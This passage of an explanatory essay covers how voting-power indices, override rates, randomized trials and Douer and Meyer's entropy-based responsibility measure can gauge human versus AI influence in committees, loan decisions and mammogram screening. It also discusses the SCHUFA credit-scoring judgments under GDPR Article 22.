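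Albert also objected that the theory is not empirical and, as quoted by Felsenthal and Machover, "can safely be ignored by political scientists". The replies appeared together as *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*. Felsenthal and Machover answered that the theory does make testable predictions. They had calculated that the Treaty of Nice's voting rule would make it so hard for a 27-member EU Council to pass anything that the Council would tend towards deadlock. Christian List's reply, *The voting power approach*, agreed with Albert that the theory has no falsifiable implications but held that political scientists would be unwise to ignore it. Dennis Leech argued in *The utility of the voting power approach* that Albert had attacked only one part of a wider method for studying voting systems.

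The prediction about the Council supports the indices less than it seems to. It concerns the power of the whole body to act, not how power is distributed among its members, and Felsenthal and Machover concede that other theories might predict the same thing. Their argument about design is stronger, because someone drafting voting rules can compare them without forecasting anyone's vote.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, challenged that argument by testing Penrose's square-root rule against election data. The rule gives each representative power in proportion to the square root of the population, and it assumes that larger electorates have much closer elections in percentage terms. If voters tossed coins, a state with four times as many voters would typically have half the percentage margin. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, a state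 with four times as many voters typically had a margin only about a fifth smaller. Gelman and colleagues found a similar pattern in elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections.

They attribute the difference to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. To check this, they removed the national swing from each year's results and assigned the 435 congressional districts at random to imaginary states. The coin-toss pattern then appeared almost exactly. Without this adjustment, the chance of casting a decisive vote falls nearly in proportion to the number of voters, not to its square root. Giving states votes in proportion to population is therefore roughly fair, and Banzhaf's finding that large states have an advantage was mistaken.

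A shared AI adviser affects committee members much as a national swing affects voters, although a committee of five is far too small for the result about state size to matter. In a body of 101 humans who vote by tossing coins, each has about an 8% chance of being decisive. If each instead adopts the same advice 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, the vote splits about 91 to 10 and that chance is practically zero. Votes in small human bodies can also be dependent without AI. Kaniovski's *Theorems for Exchangeable Binary Random Variables with Applications to Voting Theory* cites votes in the nine-judge US Supreme Court as overwhelming evidence against independence.

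*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment. Participants traded votes in supervised online chat rooms designed to remove most other political influences, and two standard indices reflected the power they gained from their votes. This doesn't contradict Gelman and colleagues, because the experiment removed the kind of shared influence that makes elections differ from coin tosses. It supports using the indices to describe what a voting rule contributes when everything else is equal.

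### Adding probabilities

The most general repair is to let the analyst choose how likely each combination of votes is. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, measure both success and decisiveness from two inputs, the voting rule and a probability for every combination of votes. If $P(S)$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ vote yes, the chance that member $i$ is decisive is

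$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big] \big( P(S) + P(S \cup \{i\}) \big).$$

If all combinations are equally likely, each has probability $1/2^n$ and the formula gives the Penrose–Banzhaf power. With the right probabilities, it also gives the humans' 0.25 alongside identical AI members, 0.18 with the adviser, and 86% behind the gates. It gives no score for the adviser, who has no vote. The probabilities must come from another source, and a body of eight members needs 256 of them.

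Kaniovski's correction requires much less information. *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (Kaniovski, 2007) calculates the error in Penrose–Banzhaf power under simple majority with equal votes, when all members have the same approval rate and every pair of votes has the same correlation. The effect of the correlation is linear. For example, in a committee of three whose members each vote yes half the time, a member's vote is decisive with probability $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the correlation between two votes. The adviser in the earlier example produced a correlation of 0.64, for which the formula again gives 0.18. The effect of an approval rate other than one half is not linear, as the panel's formula $6p^2(1-p)^2$ illustrates.

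With more members, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often the votes split evenly, so an analyst also has to make an assumption about larger groups. Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, made such an assumption and examined every possible voting rule with up to six members. Both indices tended to overestimate power when votes were positively correlated, and the Shapley–Shubik index was usually closer to the truth. The three advised humans fit this pattern, since their true figure is 0.18, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives them 1/3 and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives them 1/2. The payment chain is an exception, because the human there gains from correlation between the gates. Kaniovski and Das conclude that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure may be ideal for writing a constitution, and that the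 Shapley–Shubik index is better for studying power once the constitution is written.

A single average correlation can also hide dangerous cases. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of AI judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. For a hybrid body, it is therefore better to measure correlations separately for pairs of AI members, pairs of humans, and mixed pairs.

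Neither repair is a priori once its probabilities come from the members' voting record. Laruelle and Valenciano's model includes the a priori measure as the special case in which the analyst has no information and treats all combinations of votes as equally likely. A drafter can use Kaniovski's formulas to see what would happen under various correlations, but needs evidence about the members to pick one as the true value.

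### Adding preferences

Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed a measure in 2004 that accounts for what members want and the order in which they act. It measures how much the outcome would change if one member's preference changed slightly, given that everyone behaves strategically. Suppose an AI system without a vote proposes a spending limit, and three humans accept or reject it by majority. If they reject it, nothing is spent. The humans would ideally spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their ideal. If they could choose any amount by majority, they would settle on $20 million. But if the AI system's target is $35 million, it can propose that amount, and two humans will accept because it is closer to their ideals than zero.

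Raising the AI system's target by $1 million raises the limit by $1 million, while a small change in any human's preference has no effect. The AI system therefore has a sensitivity of 1 and the humans have 0, the reverse of their voting power. If the AI system wanted $50 million, it could get only $40 million, the most that the human who prefers $20 million would accept. Raising that human's ideal by $1 million would then raise the limit by $2 million. This approach can account for agenda setting, which Garrett and Tsebelis said the indices could not.

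Their complaint about instability still applies to results for one particular set of preferences. Suppose the five-seat panel chooses a limit by majority and its members prefer $10 million, $20 million, $25 million, $30 million and $40 million. Only the middle member can change the outcome by slightly changing its preference. If that member is A1, and H3's preference drops from $30 million to $24 million, H3 becomes the middle member and A1's sensitivity falls from 1 to 0, although A1 has not changed.

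Averaging over many possible preferences removes the jumps. If every preference is drawn independently from the same range, each member again scores 1/5. If A1 and A2 always share one preference, the pair is in the middle half the time and each human is in the middle a sixth of the time. These are the Shapley–Shubik scores for the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], and the humans' combined share is again 50%.

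Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued in 2005 that a power index cannot be based on preferences, because power is an ability and what a person is able to do does not depend on what that person wants. A human with a veto who agrees with every proposal still has the veto, so a lack of conflict does not show a lack of power. The objection is weaker against a measure of what would happen if a member wanted something else, since that measures ability. Their point matters for AI members because a supplier's update can suddenly change what a system favours.

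The averaged version of Napel and Widgrén's measure can count as a priori if every member's preferences are drawn from the same distribution and the procedure is written down. It uses more of the rules than the standard indices do, including who proposes and who votes last. If it uses estimated preferences for the actual members instead, it describes one committee at one time.

A drafter can also turn some facts about behaviour into rules. If the charter requires A1 and A2 to run on the same model and cast the same vote, the decision rule is [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], and the human share of 50% is a priori. If the charter does not mention their models, the drafter can calculate the overruling rate for both independent and identical AI members and report the range, 19% to 38%. The true rate lies in that range if the humans' votes are independent coin tosses and the AI members agree at least half the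 time.

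## Comparing formal power with what human members actually decide

The simplest setting for measuring how far people follow AI advice is one person working with one AI system.

Suppose a bank's loan officer decides 1,000 applications. For each one, an AI system recommends approval or refusal, and the officer is free to ignore it. The Penrose–Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices therefore both give the officer 1 and the system 0, however often the officer follows the recommendations.

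### Override rates

Boudreaux of RAND suggests tracking the override rate, which is how often the human's final decision differs from the AI system's recommendation. Unlike the overruling rate, it can be measured even when the AI system has no vote. It is easy to collect because most software already stores the recommendation and the decision.

Suppose the officer overrides the system in 30 of the 1,000 cases, or 3%. The officer may have read every file, formed an opinion and found that the system was nearly always right. The officer may have disagreed much more often but deferred to the system. Or the officer may have accepted everything except the 30 recommendations with an obvious mistake, such as a loan to someone who had died. The rate is 3% in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a careful reviewer with a good AI system from one who just clicks "accept".

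A high override rate is also hard to interpret. An officer who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would have an override rate of 100%, but anyone who controlled the recommendations could get any decision they wanted by recommending the opposite.

An override rate also depends on which cases are counted. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which the AI model decides alone when it is confident and passes the remaining cases to a person. If the bank's system decided 900 applications itself and the officer overrode 20 of the other 100, the bank could report an override rate of 20%, although the officer changed the result in only 2% of all cases. The paper compares this arrangement with a policy under which a person decides every case, and assigns a degree of blame to the choice between them. This is sensible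 because the officer can't override decisions they never see, and somebody else chose the confidence threshold.

### Recording the human's vote first

A bank can learn more by asking the officer to record one decision before seeing the system's recommendation and a final decision afterwards. Suppose the two records look like this.

| Officer's first vote | Cases | Final decision follows the system | Final decision overrides it |
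|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the system | 850 | 850 | 0 |
| Disagrees with the system | 150 | 120 | 30 |

The officer gave way in 120 of the 150 disagreements, or 80%. The system therefore changed 12% of all decisions, four times the share that the officer overrode. An officer who had disagreed only 30 times and never given way would have the same 3% override rate, but the system would have changed none of the decisions.

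The same method works for a committee. Suppose H1 and H2 first vote no and H3 votes yes, the AI adviser recommends yes, and H2 switches. The minutes will show that a human majority passed the proposal two to one. Only the first votes show that the humans would have rejected it. For an adviser without a vote, the nearest equivalent to an overruling rate is the share of decisions in which the first and final votes give different outcomes. Committee members also persuade each other, so the secretary would need to record the votes again after the advice and before the discussion to separate the adviser's influence from the members'.

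Comparing first and final votes can overstate or understate the system's influence, because people who know that a recommendation is coming may put less effort into the first vote, and people who have committed themselves may be slower to change their minds. The comparison also misses any influence the system had before the first vote, for example by writing the summary of the application that the officer read.

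Whether the officer was right to give way is a separate question that depends on what happened later. If the 120 changes were split evenly, 60 went from refusal to approval, and the bank can see whether those customers repaid. The other 60 went from approval to refusal, and the bank can't see whether those applicants would have repaid because it never lent to them.

### Withholding or switching the advice

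A randomized trial avoids the need for a first vote. The bank stores a recommendation for every application but shows it to the officer in a random half of cases. If the officer's decision matches the stored recommendation 97% of the time when it is visible and 85% when it is hidden, showing it raises agreement by 12 percentage points. Random assignment makes the two halves comparable, so the quality of the AI system can't explain the difference.

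Agreement needs to be compared case by case because overall approval rates can hide the effect of the advice. The officer might approve half the applications with or without it, but approve different people.

Trials need many decisions. With 500 applications in each half, the margin of error on the 12-point effect is about 3.5 points. SKAI cast at most 42 votes in 2025. If Samruk-Kazyna had hidden SKAI's conclusions from the other directors for a random half of those votes, the margin would have been roughly 17 points, and a 12-point effect would have been indistinguishable from zero. A board with so few votes would have to add practice cases or pool its records with those of similar boards.

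A harsher test switches the advice, giving the same file to some officers with a recommendation to approve and to others with a recommendation to refuse. If 90% of the first group approve it and 40% of the second group do, the recommendation shifts the approval rate by 50 percentage points. This is Gelman's subtraction, but the trial assigns the advice at random, so the analyst does not have to assume that nothing else affects it.

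Switched advice shows how people respond to wrong recommendations. This response matters most for safety, but it is hard to observe with an accurate system because such a system is rarely wrong. A bank can't ethically switch advice on real applications, so it would have to use old files or a drill. Officers who know that some recommendations are false will also trust the system less, so the result may understate how much they normally defer to it.

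### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) offer a single number for how much a human actually contributes to the outcome of a joint decision. They call this contribution causal responsibility and distinguish it from role responsibility, which is the duties that an organisation gives someone.

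It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A decision that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is always yes has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$.

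Let $Z$ be the action finally taken. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_m$ be the data that the automated system collects, $Y_a$ its analysis of them, and $Y_s$ the action it selects. Human responsibility is

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}.$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once all the automated system's variables are known. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this remaining uncertainty to the human, because their model has no other source of noise. The score is 0 if the system's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of them.

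When the system only gives a classification or recommendation $Y$ and the human then chooses the action $X$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}.$$

For the loan officer, suppose the system recommends approval in 500 cases and the 30 overrides are split evenly.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 485 | 15 |
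| System recommends refusal | 15 | 485 |

Recommendations and decisions are each split 500 to 500, so $H(Y) = H(X) = 1$. The joint entropy comes from the four cells:

$$H(X,Y) = 2 \times 0.485\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.485} + 2 \times 0.015\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.015} \approx 1.194.$$

The officer's responsibility is (1.194 − 1)/1, or about 0.19. This is much larger than the 3% override rate because entropy gives rare events, such as overrides, a lot of weight. With the same even split, other override rates give the following scores.

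| Override rate | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 3% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last row shows an advantage over the plain override rate. Someone who always does the opposite of the recommendation scores 0, because the system's output already determines what they do.

The fifth and sixth rows show a limitation of the score. An officer who ignored the system and tossed a coin would override it half the time and score 1, so a high score doesn't imply that the officer used any judgement.

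The score is also lower when the officer and the system agree independently. If the officer had stuck to every first vote, the system would have had no influence, but the two would still have agreed in 850 cases. Assuming an even split again, the score would be 0.61. The formula measures how well the system's output predicts the decision, and the votes of two honest assessors of the same file will predict each other. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's *unique* contribution, and on that reading 0.61 is reasonable, since the officer adds less when the system would mostly have reached the same decision alone. But then the score measures how replaceable the human is, not how much the system influenced them. The fall from 0.61 to 0.19 between first and final votes is a better sign of influence than either score.

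The measure is undefined when a human approves everything, because $H(X)$ is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. Scores for a signatory who approves nearly everything will depend on a handful of refusals.

Douer and Meyer also assume that the system is stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its behaviour doesn't drift and that a long enough record is representative. They suggest calculating the score repeatedly while people are still learning, to see whether it settles. Repeated calculation would also be necessary for any AI member whose supplier updates it.

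### Last word, small contribution

Their main application is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while a human decides whether to engage. The human can stop an attack that the system proposes and order one that it doesn't. Under the voting rule, the human is therefore a dictator with a power of 1.

Douer and Meyer's model gives a very different answer. It assumes a rational human who knows how good the system is and agrees with its designers about which errors are worse. Detection sensitivity, written $d'$, measures how well each party can tell targets from other objects. It is the distance between the average signals from the two kinds of object, in standard deviations. In their numerical example, the human's responsibility is below 20% when the system's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, and close to 0 when it is more than three times the human's.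 They conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

The two answers don't conflict, because one concerns what the human can do and the other what a sensible human would do. When the system's designers weigh errors very differently from the human, and so set a different threshold for calling something a target, the human's responsibility rises, even if the system is much better at detection. With a system three times as sensitive as the human, a tenfold difference in thresholds raises the human's responsibility from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A rational human defers to a better system if its designers weigh errors as the human does, and stops deferring if they don't. A person can stop deferring only if the rule gives them the last word, so formal power is worth having even when the observed share is small.

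Douer and Meyer considered and rejected a measure closer to the power indices, the counterfactual pivotality model. It sets a person's responsibility for an outcome at $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's action decisive. On the five-seat panel, a member on the winning side scores 1 after a three–two vote, 1/2 after a four–one vote and 1/3 after a unanimous one. They object that the model scores one known set of past actions, while a designer needs an average over future cases. That objection does not apply to the power indices, which already average over possible votes, or to Laruelle and Valenciano's version, which can use observed probabilities. Their stronger objection is that most humans and machines do interdependent jobs and are neither full substitutes nor full complements. Counting changed votes therefore misses most of what an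 adviser does.

### What the students did

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments at Tel Aviv University. In a simplified factory inspection, participants accepted or rejected rectangles that represented manufactured items. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green signal showed how an automated system had classified each item.

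In the first experiment, 60 students did either a hard version of the task ($d' = 1$) or an easier one ($d' = 2.3$). Each student made 100 decisions with a less accurate system, which classified 69% of items correctly, and 100 with an accurate one, which classified 87% correctly. Half the students at each difficulty used the less accurate system first. Four items in ten were defective. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. They learned after every decision whether they had been right.

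In the second experiment, 30 students all did the hard version, using two systems that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One system's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other's was so low that it signalled red for 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. The next table compares the responsibility the model predicted for a perfectly rational person with the average Douer and Meyer measured.

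| Student | System | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, matching threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Less accurate (second experiment) | Accurate, different threshold | 73% | 85% |

The order is close to what the model predicts, and Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured columns. That figure overstates how well the model fits, because a constant gap doesn't affect a correlation, and measured responsibility was on average 16 points higher than predicted. The error was largest, at more than 30 points in both experiments, where a weak human worked with a strong system, which is also the combination that worries people most about AI in committees.

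Surprisingly, the less accurate students relied too little on the accurate system. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 by combining its signals with their own guesses, while the system alone had 2.3. The larger human share made the decisions worse, and the students would have done better by copying the signal every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this low reliance to people overestimating their own ability.

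The last two rows support leaving the final decision to humans. Students took a 43% share when working with a system whose priorities matched theirs, and 85% with an equally sensitive system whose priorities differed. They noticed the mismatch from experience, without having the threshold explained to them.

The measured figures have the same weakness as the loan example. An accurate student who ignored the accurate system would have scored about 78%, because both were judging the same items. The 60% in the table should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 78%, not 100%.

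The participants were students, mostly engineers, doing a simple visual task with money at stake and immediate feedback, so the results are not enough to conclude that people in general trust AI systems too little. A board member who never learns whether a decision was right has much less chance to calibrate their trust, and may trust AI too much.

The students also rated how much they had contributed. Across the six conditions, their ratings correlated closely with measured responsibility (0.94), but the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had actually contributed. A questionnaire may therefore rank AI systems correctly by how much they leave to the human, yet still give a wrong result for a system that only seems impressive.

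A more recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), asked participants to oversee a system and varied how many actions the technology let them select. The number of selectable actions strongly affected how much moral responsibility participants assigned to the human overseer (H = 98.87, p < .001, where a larger H means answers differ more between conditions). It had a smaller effect on the responsibility they assigned to the system (H = 11.35) and no significant effect on the responsibility they assigned to the developer. It also affected the accuracy and speed of decisions.

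The overseer makes the final choice in every condition of such an experiment, so the voting rule for that step never changes, but participants' judgements of responsibility did. An override log would not show the cause, because nobody can override in favour of an option that the system has already removed. A body that uses AI to shorten its list of options should keep the removed options and have a person examine a sample of them.

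### When the AI system is a reader

In many breast-cancer screening programmes, two people separately read each mammogram to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements. If an AI system replaces one of the two readers, it and the remaining human reader each give a formal reading of every image.

A recall happens if both readers want it, or if one does and the arbitrator agrees. This amounts to needing two yes votes out of three, so the human reader, the AI reader and the human arbitrator each have a Penrose–Banzhaf power of 1/2, and the humans hold two-thirds of the normalised scores. But the arbitrator only reviews cases where the readers disagree. The following numbers are invented to show what a programme with these rules could learn from its records.

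| Human reader | AI reader | Mammograms | Arbitrator recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | No recall | 9,300 | Not consulted |
| Recall | Recall | 200 | Not consulted |
| Recall | No recall | 200 | 100 |
| No recall | Recall | 300 | 90 |

The arbitrator settles 500 of the 10,000 cases (5%), siding with the human reader in 310 and the AI reader in 190. The AI reading was decisive in those 190 cases, because the opposite reading would have matched the human reader's and reversed the result. The arbitrator has a power of 1/2 under the rule but settles only 5% of the recorded cases, mainly because most women have no sign of cancer and two competent readers usually agree about that.

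The table can't show how often the AI reading was decisive in the 9,500 cases where the readers agreed. If the arbitrator would have recalled a woman whom both readers cleared, either reader could have changed the outcome by voting differently. The programme could estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of agreed cases to the arbitrator without revealing that the readers agreed. If the arbitrator wanted to recall 5 of 500 sampled women whom both readers had cleared, the AI reading would have been decisive for about 93 of all 9,300 such women, and its count of decisive cases would rise by half.

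If the human reader can see the AI system's marks before finishing, the two readings aren't independent, and the 9,500 agreements are much less useful as a double check. If the arbitrator knows which reading came from the machine, the 310 to 190 split may reflect the arbitrator's attitude to machines as much as a judgement about the images. A programme can prevent both problems by locking the human reading before showing the AI system's marks and by hiding the source of each reading from the arbitrator.

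### The SCHUFA judgment

Courts have had to decide when a person with final authority has left the decision to a machine. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. Douer and Meyer expected institutions to comply by involving a person who would in practice rely largely on the system.

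The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

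The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023). Article 22(1) has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the scoring was automated. The effects were significant because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

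The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The Court therefore concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in the bank's refusal. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

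The bank held the only vote and SCHUFA had none, so every a priori index would have given the bank all the power, which supports SCHUFA's position. The Court relied instead on the observed fact that a low score nearly always led to refusal. This makes the score close to a veto, but it doesn't show that a high score secured a loan. It also doesn't show that the bank deferred to the score, because a bank that had studied the same applicant without it might have refused as well. The judgment doesn't require proof that the bank would have decided differently without the score, and a customer could hardly provide any.

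Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed that problem of proof when it ruled on four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), a court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores without establishing whether they had decisively influenced anyone's contract. The Federal Court set those rulings aside but made the influence easier to prove. If a person shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time, the court presumes that the decision depended substantially on the score. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026) adds that SCHUFA can rebut the presumption.

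Inferring influence from timing alone is a weak way to measure it, but it makes sense as a rule of evidence because the bank's records could show what role the score played and the customer has no access to them. A hybrid body could similarly presume that an AI adviser determined any decision that matched its advice, unless the humans can show a first vote or their own written reasons.

The commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* welcomes the presumption but criticises the ruling for giving people a right to a detailed explanation only after they have suffered a concrete disadvantage. This limit also matters outside credit scoring, because a rule that applies only after individual harm gives nobody the right to examine a system's influence across all cases, which an override log or a trial would show.

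In an Austrian case about a customer turned away by a mobile phone operator, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* describes the EU case law as holding that a complex formula is not enough, but that it can help to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This applies the idea of a decisive vote to a fact about the applicant instead of a committee member.

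Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* reports that SCHUFA's new score, introduced on 17 March 2026, uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and a points system that lets people recalculate their own result. Lenders must still provide genuine human intervention where Article 22 applies. The October rulings concern the old score, which SCHUFA plans to abolish by the end of 2028, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesgerichtshof urteilt heute zu Transparenz beim alten Schufa-Score* (2026). An amendment to German data protection law, intended to make credit scoring more transparent, was due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

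Article 22 protects individuals, so it doesn't apply to a board that votes on budgets. It could apply to a committee that decides on loans, jobs or benefits for particular people, if its members nearly always follow an AI system's score.

### Reporting both shares

The observed share can be lower or higher than the formal share, and the two kinds of gap need different responses. The loan officer has all the formal power but changes few decisions, and can take back control as soon as somebody notices the AI system going wrong. On the eight-seat board, if SKAI always votes yes, each human director has more power in practice than under the rule. That extra power lasts only until SKAI votes differently, and the directors can't keep it by being more attentive.

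It is better to measure the gap by calculating the same quantity twice, first from the rule and then from the record, so that the two figures can be compared directly. For the three humans with a shared adviser, each human's chance of being decisive was 0.5 under the rule and 0.18 with the advice. A body shouldn't subtract a responsibility score from a formal share, because they measure different things. For example, an officer with a formal share of 100% and a responsibility score of 0.19 has not lost 81% of their power.

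For the loan officer, a short table would be enough.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human share under the rule | 100% | Bank's procedure |
| Decisions that override the system | 3% | 1,000 decisions |
| Decisions that changed after the advice | 12% | First and final votes |
| Agreement with the system, advice shown and hidden | 97% and 85% | Random trial |
| Responsibility score, first and final votes | 0.61 and 0.19 | Same record |

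Each line should state the number of cases it is based on and the version of the AI system, and the bank should start a new count when the supplier changes the model. The bank should also report routine and high-stakes decisions separately, since an officer who defers on small loans but argues about large ones would otherwise appear to defer on everything.
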